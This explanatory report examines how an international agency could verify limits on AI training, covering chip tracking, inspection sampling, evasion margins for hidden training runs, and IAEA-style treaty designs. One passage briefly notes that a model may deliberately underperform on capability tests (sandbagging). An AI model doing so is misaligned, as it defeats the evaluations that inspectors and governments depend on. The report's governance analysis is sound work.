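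Large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The researchers caution that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and they cannot rule out that someone could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

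Governments could also cut off the supply of new chips. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A country that lost access to these suppliers could not easily replace them. It would still have the chips it had already bought, and it might smuggle in more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, do not give off radiation that border guards can detect.

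Many proposed rules set their limits in compute. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Compute can't be seen or stored, so inspectors would have to work it out from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. They could locate compute or deny access to it only by controlling the chips.

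Model weights are more like a finished bomb than like plutonium, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model immediately. They are also the hardest candidate to control. Shavit (2023) noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people can copy weights without leaving a trace, so inspectors could never be sure they had counted every copy. Ansari adds that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make theft a little easier to notice. Even so, a government can deny weights to others only for as long as the developer keeps them secure.

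Staff are easier to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development, though the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He guesses that a criminal ban on such research would reduce work on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. But the people who carried on might not need much equipment. Researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. AI systems are also doing more of the research, so counting people will become less useful to inspectors.

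Governments worry about what a model can do, but inspectors can measure that only by testing a model that already exists. A weak test can miss a dangerous ability, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests also can't find models that inspectors don't know about. But they can show that a model is dangerous even if its developer trained it with unusually little compute, so they work best as a second check on models that inspectors have found by other means.

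Most researchers propose tracking chips and the data centres that house them. Ansari gives three reasons: large computing sites are detectable, governments can exclude buyers from the chip market, and the amount of computation can be measured and compared with a limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered tracking electricity, data or algorithms instead. They found that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space. Tracking any of these would require inspectors to intrude on many more people.

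A chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium, because it can be used repeatedly to make something dangerous. When a state diverts plutonium, some is missing from the store, but a developer can train a forbidden model without moving any chips. AI inspectors would therefore need to know both where the chips were and what they had computed.

### How an inspection regime would work

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework the IAEA uses and divided inspection into four checks, of which a cheat needs to get past only the weakest. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers had used their chips as declared, that those uses obeyed the rules, that known data centres had done no undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre.

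The process would start with AI companies and cloud providers declaring which large clusters they owned and what they used them for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size before it starts. Both countries would legally require companies to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. The agreement would serve as a warning system, without limiting what either country built. Daley thinks this is a more modest bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still a useful one.

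Chip accounting would begin at the factory. Inspectors would record each new chip and follow it through packaging, sale and installation, while owners would declare the chips they already had. Between visits, software could check that a chip was roughly where its owner said it was. A trusted server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

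Nvidia is introducing location checks for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not to identify the building it is in.

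Inspectors would settle that question by visiting the site, where they would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and look for signs of tampering with seals, cameras or the chips themselves. Ansari considers such inspections possible today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and the use of timing signals to locate a chip as new but not invasive. Governments could also station inspectors permanently at the most important laboratories. Scher notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Uppsala, expects that a treaty among many countries would need a hybrid of existing regimes, such as the IAEA's inspections and the mutual inspections under the 1987 missile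 treaty.

### Finding out what the chips computed

The hardest step is establishing what the chips in a data centre have been used for. Shavit, then at Harvard, published the first detailed design for this in March 2023. Software built into each chip would save part of the model's weights at random moments, along with their short digital fingerprint, which the owner could not alter. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and check whether the declared training would have produced those weights. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a violation.

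Shavit also worked out how many chips inspectors would have to sample. He assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP. To finish in 30 days, that run needs roughly 1,300 chips, or about one in every 7,800. On average a chip saves its weights once every ten days, so about 95% of the chips involved would hold evidence by the end of the month. A single random check therefore has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of finding something. If q is that chance and inspectors check s chips, then:

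Probability of missing the run = (1 − q)^s

A 90% chance of catching the training run requires checking about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, and that alone would double the number of checks. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would cut the number to about a tenth, because a larger run leaves evidence on more chips. The size of the inspectorate is therefore manageable, but the technology is a bigger problem. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary features, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He expected inspectors would have to exempt some chips until somebody found such a method.

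Later researchers added methods that depend less on the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Sensors could also measure a cluster's power use, and inspectors could repeat parts of a declared run on computers they trust and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would provide raw evidence about known sites but would not help find hidden ones.

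A small percentage error in accounting for computation can be large enough to hide a training run. If a company runs a million chips for a year and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, together they perform about 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP. Inspectors who can account for that only to within 1% are uncertain about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than a whole frontier training run under the House bill's definition. The IAEA has the same difficulty at plants that process plutonium in bulk. An AI inspectorate could count every chip correctly and still not know what some of them did, which is why Baker and colleagues want several independent methods used at once.

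Once inspectors know which model a developer trained, they can evaluate it, for example by testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. If the rules require tests before release, they can also check that the developer ran them. But inspectors can only apply the rules governments give them. Baker and colleagues warn that even a well-verified test score does not show that the rule behind the test prevents the harm it was written to prevent.

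Under most proposals, the last step would be for inspectors to report violations to governments, as the IAEA does, and leave the punishment to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors should first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and if necessary demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. Advance agreement would be necessary because a training run might finish before diplomats could arrange to meet.

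### How long a forbidden training run takes

The time a run takes depends on its size and on how many chips the developer uses:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, or about 290 days on 10,000. This assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, so 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

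The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of the most dangerous nuclear material within a month. An AI inspectorate that visited the larger site once a month could arrive just after the run had finished, but it would have at least nine chances to catch the run at the smaller site. A developer who wants to finish quickly needs a site that draws about 100 MW and is hard to hide, while one that uses a smaller site has to keep it secret for most of a year. Inspectors would need to monitor the largest sites continuously. Making any large undeclared run a violation from its first day, as in Daley's example, would also help, because inspectors would not have to wait until the run passed the limit.

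More efficient training weakens these safeguards. If the FLOP required for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four. With chips of the same speed, the training times are:

| Compute needed | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (today) | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
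| 10^25 FLOP (in two years) | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (in four years) | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

In four years, then, a developer could train the same model in a month on 1,000 chips. The chips would draw about 1 MW, far too little for satellites to reliably spot the facility. Training would also take only a hundredth of the compute that a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP allows, so the developer would not have to declare the model. Faster chips would shorten all these times.

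Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have many more places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The strictest limits in the proposals they list range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from Scher's institute under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development. The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. No satellite could find a cluster that small, so the draft depends on tracking the chips themselves.

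Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of a regime to fail as the limit falls. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips and monitoring known sites, because neither depends on a site's size. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. An inspectorate with that aim could raise its limit as the frontier advances, but it would have to accept that older dangerous models would become easy to make.

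### Trade secrets and security

Inspections that reassure one country may also help it steal from or attack the country it inspects. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side needed to inspect the other, which would also let it spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

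AI laboratories have more to lose than most nuclear plants, because their main product is a file that can be stolen. Even a record of chip activity might reveal something about a company's training methods. Daley argues that as software gets better at spotting violations in these records, it will also get better at extracting secrets from them. If inspectors are shown less in order to protect those secrets, they will be less certain of their findings, and opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

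Researchers hope to get around this with confidential computing, a security feature of some chips. The developer and the inspectors agree on a testing program and examine its code. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, the program tests it inside a protected part of the chip, and only a short result comes out, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could still break existing versions. According to Ansari, the feature also did not yet work across many of Nvidia's H100s at once, as a frontier training run would require.

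*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes a data centre that all parties have checked and that runs the sensitive tests for everyone. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues more broadly that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. More simply, Shavit suggested that companies unwilling to have foreign inspectors in their buildings could remove the storage drives and send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

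An attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Countries without such weapons may give more weight to the example of Iran, whose declared nuclear sites Israel and the United States bombed in 2025.

### How ready the methods are

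The verification methods that need the least cooperation are the most developed, but they reveal the least. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use alone, such as satellite images, those that require access for inspectors, and those that need an agreement about the hardware. Ansari later rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms and found that power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records and physical inspections were already usable. Chip registers and location software needed more engineering but no basic research. Meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a company had trained, which would be among the most useful mechanisms for a treaty, still needed research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that enough of the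 new chips would take another four years to come into use.

Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their conclusion is fairly robust because they deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI weapons, since no army wants a rival to inspect its weapons in detail.

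Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, thought that methods based on people, such as interviews and whistleblower protection, could start with little preparation. They thought a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until those had improved a lot, but they did not give a date. Scher's model for whistleblowing is an American programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties in financial cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such a programme would be harder to run in a country that treats informants as traitors, though Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

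Engineers have begun to build some of the hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo makes this equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. These are real tests, but a rack is tiny compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a cooperative test team is easier to defend against than a state's intelligence service.

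These estimates fit badly with Altman's view in February 2026 that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. If he is right, any agreement reached before then will have to rely on satellites, site visits, company records and people willing to talk. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using the enforcement of American export controls to test methods that a later treaty could adopt. That would give engineers useful practice, but China may be reluctant to trust equipment that the United States first used to deny it chips.

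### Where the nuclear comparison fails and where it holds

The biggest difference is that software can be copied. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can lock it up so that the thief no longer has it, but inspectors who watch a developer delete a forbidden model may still not know whether a copy exists elsewhere. Late detection is worse for AI in this respect, so an inspectorate would have to put most of its effort into catching forbidden training runs before they end.

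Inspectors would also have more trouble telling peaceful work from dangerous work in AI. Shavit compares AI chips with centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for either a power station or a bomb. But uranium enriched to 60% is itself a warning sign, because power stations rarely need anything close to that. A chip training a model to design medicines looks the same from outside as one training a model to design poisons, and the same model may do both. Most AI computing is also ordinary commercial work, so inspections that slowed it down would soon meet powerful opposition.

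Harm can also come before a model's release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, though inspectors monitoring the data centre might at least have known that the models were running. Harm can also come without a large training run. Ansari lists several ways a model can become more capable after its main training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and a model can also do better with more computing time for each answer. Inspectors who counted only the main training run would miss both. The House bill adds fine-tuning to the total, but not the compute a model uses once it is in service.

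Defenders of the comparison say a country that wants frontier AI needs chips whose supply depends on a handful of companies, and a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Making a nuclear bomb similarly takes rare materials and large industrial plants. They also argue that critics hold AI inspectors to a standard the IAEA has never met. Ansari thinks AI hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

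This is a good defence of inspecting the largest developers today, but it depends on conditions that may not last. China is building its own chip industry, and developers are learning to train models across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. By 2026 they had done so with models of up to 10 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. Ansari expects the concentration of chip manufacturing to give governments enough control for such measures until some time between 2032 and 2036. Governments that agreed to track chips before then could follow each new one from the factory, and would have to search only for those already sold. If they waited until many countries made advanced chips, they would have many more untracked chips to find.

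## The proposals compared with the IAEA, and the case for and against a treaty-based agency

The table compares the IAEA with the proposals of three American developers and with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The row for OpenAI in 2026 combines the forum Altman proposed in July with the standards plan the company published in September.

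| | Legal basis | Members | What triggers oversight | Inspection | Power to stop a project | Penalty | Benefit of joining | Role of the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Statute of 1957, plus a safeguards agreement with each state | 180 states | Holding nuclear material | Yes, mostly at declared sites | None over a state's own programme | Loss of assistance or membership rights; report to the Security Council | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Separate organisation that reports to the UN |
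| OpenAI, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | A threshold of capability or compute | Yes, with audits and tests | Could restrict deployment | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, 2026 | None; each government decides what to adopt | US-led group, starting with the G7 (July) or ten countries' AI safety institutes (September) | Capability benchmarks; AI that does AI research | Periodic audits (July); none (September) | None | Loss of access to American models (July) | Access to American models (July) | None |
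| Google DeepMind, 2026 | American standards body, later with the force of US law | Frontier laboratories, not states | Benchmark scores | Tests up to 30 days before release | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Loss of the US market | Prestige; access to the US market | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | US law at home; a coalition abroad | Democracies | A compute threshold | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | US government could block a release | Blocked release at home; no chips for adversaries | Chips, shared economic gains, mutual defence | None |
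| Draft treaty, 2025 | Treaty | Any state, with the US and China in charge | Training above 10^22 FLOP; any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips | Yes, at all declared clusters, and within 24 hours at suspected sites | Yes | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort | Supervised use of AI chips | Members can appeal to the Security Council |

### What the companies kept and what they left out

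The companies' 2026 plans keep the IAEA's basic incentive of offering something valuable to those who follow the rules. The IAEA offers help with civilian nuclear technology. Altman offered access to American models, Amodei offers chips, and Hassabis offers a place in the American market.

None of the plans includes agreements like those that give IAEA inspectors the right to enter a country. All three companies have proposed audits or tests, but the auditors and testers would mostly be American or would have no defined authority abroad. If Kenya or Indonesia doubted a result, its government could not ask a board on which it had a vote to look again, nor could it expect anyone to report a violation to the Security Council.

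Two of the plans would give American bodies stronger powers within the United States than the IAEA has. The IAEA can't close a reactor, whereas Amodei's regulator could block a model's release and Hassabis's standards body could eventually keep a model off the market. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to give an international authority the power to restrict deployment, but by 2026 only plans for American bodies included that power.

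OpenAI has not entirely given up the older idea. In June 2026 it wrote in *Built for Broad Benefit* that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI efforts, and that one of the organisation's goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. But the standards plan that followed in September gave no organisation that power.

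### An IAEA, a FINRA and an FAA for AI

Many people first encountered these plans in a short comparison in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which reported in July 2026 that Amodei wanted an FAA for AI, Hassabis a FINRA and Altman an IAEA. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) repeated much of this the next day. The comparison is right that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models but disagreed about how much power the government should have. Anthropic's Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that "third parties should test out AI systems".

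But the three labels don't all describe the same job. The FAA and FINRA oversee American companies, while the IAEA checks what states do. A country can have a national regulator and also belong to an international agency, as the United States does in aviation. The labels also leave out the international parts of Amodei's and Hassabis's plans.

The IAEA label makes Altman's forum sound stronger than it was. He also cited aviation and finance as models, according to SiliconANGLE, and he wanted one country to lead the forum. The trade publication Capacity quotes him at the G7 summit two weeks earlier asking for "an international forum for discussion", which would be much weaker than an inspectorate.

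Both articles also say that all three men wanted a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. But in Altman's proposal, access depended on whether a country or company followed the rules, not on how dangerous the model was.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Aviation offers a different model, in which an international body checks governments and leaves them to oversee companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body for AI, called the International AI Organization. Two of the twelve researchers who wrote it worked at Microsoft, which published a similar plan a year later.

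The organisation would write minimum standards together with national regulators, and each country would put them into its own law. A country might, for example, require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would then audit whether the country had the right laws and could enforce them. Its staff would inspect a company only if the country asked, an option that would suit small states that can't afford their own regulator.

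Countries that passed the audit would refuse imports of goods made with AI from countries that had not, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Neither measure needs a Security Council vote. Aviation already works similarly. The FAA can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country's oversight falls short of the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, and China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the organisation's minimum standards.

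Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring countries to enforce these trade restrictions in order to be certified. Countries normally hope others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule, a country that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

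Unlike an inspectorate, the design would not require foreign inspectors to see the most advanced laboratories' secrets, and governments could start without a treaty. But, like Microsoft's plan, it would make other countries rely on the American regulator's assurances. In aviation, this reliance is limited because each country can still close its own airspace. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did.

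An import ban would be harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft. Airport officials can see which airline has landed, but customs officers can't tell which model helped to design a car part, and software doesn't pass through customs. The threat of a ban would work best against companies that sell AI openly under their own names. The design also covers only civilian AI.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

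The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty is much more drastic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less computing power than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

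An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and could tighten or loosen the limits immediately in an emergency, but any change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had shown over many years that they could make such systems safe. The institute admits that the political will for this does not exist.

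The draft deals with several weaknesses of the nuclear system. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice, instead of the NPT's three months, and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Unlike the NPT, the draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

Its rule on surprise inspections requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Council has agreed by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory. This makes the rule weaker than the one the institute modelled it on, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of the council votes to stop it. The institute expects both countries to rely also on their own intelligence and on inspectors already stationed at the declared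 sites.

Under the harshest provision, a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. Other members promise not to treat this as aggression. The institute bases the provision on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not extend it to a training run. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so members could not legalise an attack on a country that had never joined. A practical objection is that attacks can leave inspectors knowing less than before, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did in 2025.

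### The case for an agency

AI can cause harm abroad more easily than nuclear energy can. Anyone with an internet connection can use many AI models, and running a model takes far less computing power than creating it. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could release a pathogen thousands of kilometres from where a model helped to design it. National laws offer little protection if the developer is in another country. This is an argument for common rules, which each government could enforce at home. Governments would also need an agency if they didn't trust one another to enforce the rules.

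The United States and China plainly don't, and each would be more willing to slow down if inspectors could confirm that the other had.

Intelligence agencies could do part of this work, but other countries have to take their findings on trust. In early 2003 the US government said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors in Iraq reported that they had found no evidence of this, and they were right. The agency's report did not prevent the war, but it gave other governments information that did not come from the US. A country accused of a secret training run would have good reason to want independent inspectors too.

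An agency open to every UN member would also give countries without frontier laboratories a say. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, objects to individual American states "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country". Other governments could object on the same grounds to one country making such decisions for the world. The UN's Geneva meeting in July was the first international AI forum for all 193 member states, according to Tanner and colleagues, but it could not adopt rules.

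A developer could also avoid the rules by moving to a country that has not accepted them, and governments are more likely to enforce rules they helped to write.

A single agency could also save effort and prevent contradictions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that poorer countries struggle to take part when the same subject comes up in many separate forums. They also describe how the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to HFCs, chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. AI could have a similar problem if an American-led forum and China's World AI Cooperation Organization write conflicting standards.

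### Would it come too late?

The nuclear system took a long time to build:

| Step | Date | Time since the first atomic bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 10 months |
| Atoms for Peace speech | December 1953 | 8 years |
| IAEA Statute takes effect | July 1957 | 12 years |
| NPT takes effect | March 1970 | 24½ years |
| Model Additional Protocol | May 1997 | Almost 52 years |

If AI oversight followed the same schedule as nuclear oversight, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its agency would open in 2034 and most countries would become obliged to accept inspections in 2047. That would be far too late if Altman is right that early superintelligence may be only a couple of years away.

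Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change was also slow, taking three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. They expect negotiations on AI to be especially difficult because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more about AI than governments do.

The best reply is that negotiations go faster with fewer countries. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Governments can also apply an agreement before they ratify it. The 1947 trade agreement never formally took effect, but countries applied it provisionally for almost half a century. The Cold War also caused much of the delay in nuclear negotiations, since Washington and Moscow barely negotiated between 1949 and 1953. A narrow agreement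 on AI is therefore possible within a year or two if the United States and China both want one. Even then, a full inspectorate with trained staff would take longer.

### Would the great powers accept it?

The White House rejects global governance of AI, and China supports the UN but has not offered to open its laboratories. This may reflect a lasting difference from the nuclear case. The great powers shared an interest in inspecting other countries' nuclear programs, but an AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the United States and China themselves.

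U.S. law is another obstacle. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected one banning nuclear tests. Congress would then have to pass laws binding American companies, as it did in 1998 after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Supporters can answer that the great powers share one interest in AI. Trager and colleagues point out that none of them wants small groups or minor states to get models that could threaten a great power. An agency could start by helping countries secure model weights and test whether open models can help to make weapons. American policy can also change quickly. Axios reported in July that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable, even as the administration publicly opposed regulation. The possibility of change is a good reason for diplomats and engineers to prepare a design,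 but it will not produce an agency while both governments hold their present positions, which is the hardest objection to answer.

### Could it enforce its rules?

An AI agency that left punishment to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, could probably do nothing to the United States or China, because each could veto any penalty.

A simple calculation shows how much penalties matter. Let G be what a country gains by cheating successfully, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average if:

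(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain from cheating (G) is 10 and the penalty for being caught (L) is 30, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of violations to make cheating a loss on average. If the penalty falls to 2, they need to catch more than 83%. If a country believes that superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to it, they need to catch more than 97%, even with a penalty of 30.

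One reply is to punish violations with trade restrictions, like those in the certification plan, that would take effect without a Security Council vote. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Such restrictions could work well against a medium-sized country that depends on exports, but much less well against China or the United States.

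Another reply is that inspectors can be useful even without penalties, because they give warning. If they report a secret training run in its first week, rivals can stop holding back, and the cheat loses most of what it hoped to gain. Early warning therefore lowers G instead of raising L. But if rivals respond this way, the agreement would probably end the first time a major power broke it, so this kind of enforcement might work only once.

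### Who would control the controllers?

An agency that decided who may train advanced AI would hold great power, and companies and governments would try to capture it. Cihon and colleagues warn that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, and they cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Under the institute's draft treaty, two governments, one of them a one-party state, would control the supply of AI chips to everyone else.

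The institute replies that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but it is a weaker justification for monitoring thousands of researchers if progress is slower than the institute fears.

Splitting the work among many bodies does not solve the problem either, because large companies can afford to send people to all of them and small countries cannot. A better safeguard is to give the agency fewer powers, as governments did when they founded the IAEA instead of the stronger authority proposed in the Baruch Plan. An AI agency that only verified facts would be much less tempting to capture than one that could stop projects, but it would need someone else to act on its findings.

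### Would its rules go out of date?

The compute limits in a treaty written now might be too high in five years. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate the institute estimates, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below even the draft's lower limit of 10^22. The institute wants to ban some research partly to prevent this.

International bodies are also hard to reform. Members have never amended the NPT. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective AI agency could block better efforts, and that if it failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in the idea.

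Treaty drafters can deal with this by keeping the main text general and putting the numbers in annexes that are easier to change, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They can also set an expiry date, so that members have to renew the rules or let them lapse. The institute's emergency power to change limits for thirty days is a sensible version of the same idea. These methods work for a number such as a compute threshold, but they would not help much if compute became a poor measure of AI's danger, because members would then need to renegotiate what the agency inspects.

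### A small coalition or every country

Governments that want an agency have to decide whom to invite first. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a choice between breadth and depth, because agreements with many members usually have weak obligations. Their example is the Paris climate agreement. Negotiators kept its legal duties light so that the United States could join without Senate approval, and the United States has since withdrawn twice.

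A small group can ask more of its members, and allies are more willing to share secrets, including the details of dangerous tests. The group could then use access to its market to attract other countries, but only if that market is large enough. Suppose a country's companies earn $5 billion a year from exporting products made with AI, and meeting the group's standards would cost $2 billion. The country will join only if the group buys more than 40% of those exports, because exclusion would then cost it more than meeting the standards.

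The number of countries in a treaty matters less than whether the main rivals are among them. In 1922 the five naval powers that were racing to build battleships, including the United States, Britain and Japan, agreed to limit them and scrapped dozens of ships. The treaty held until Japan no longer wanted the limits and announced in 1934 that it would leave. Amodei told the G7 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Brookings, but his coalition of democracies would leave out China, the country most likely to overtake its members.

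The institute's draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere reached the same point. Only an agreement that covered every country could hold for longer. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that a small group of countries can begin the work and that a long pause would eventually need nearly every country.

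Starting with every UN member would give the agency legitimacy from the first day, and no country would have to accept rules it had no part in writing. But most members would have no frontier laboratory to open to inspectors, and the few that did could weaken the treaty's text or refuse to sign it.

The IAEA's founders combined the two approaches. The United States first discussed the Statute with a few Western allies and uranium suppliers. In 1956 it enlarged the group to twelve countries, including India and the United States' main rival, the Soviet Union. This group wrote most of the text. That autumn about 80 countries debated the draft at the UN and could change it before they approved it.

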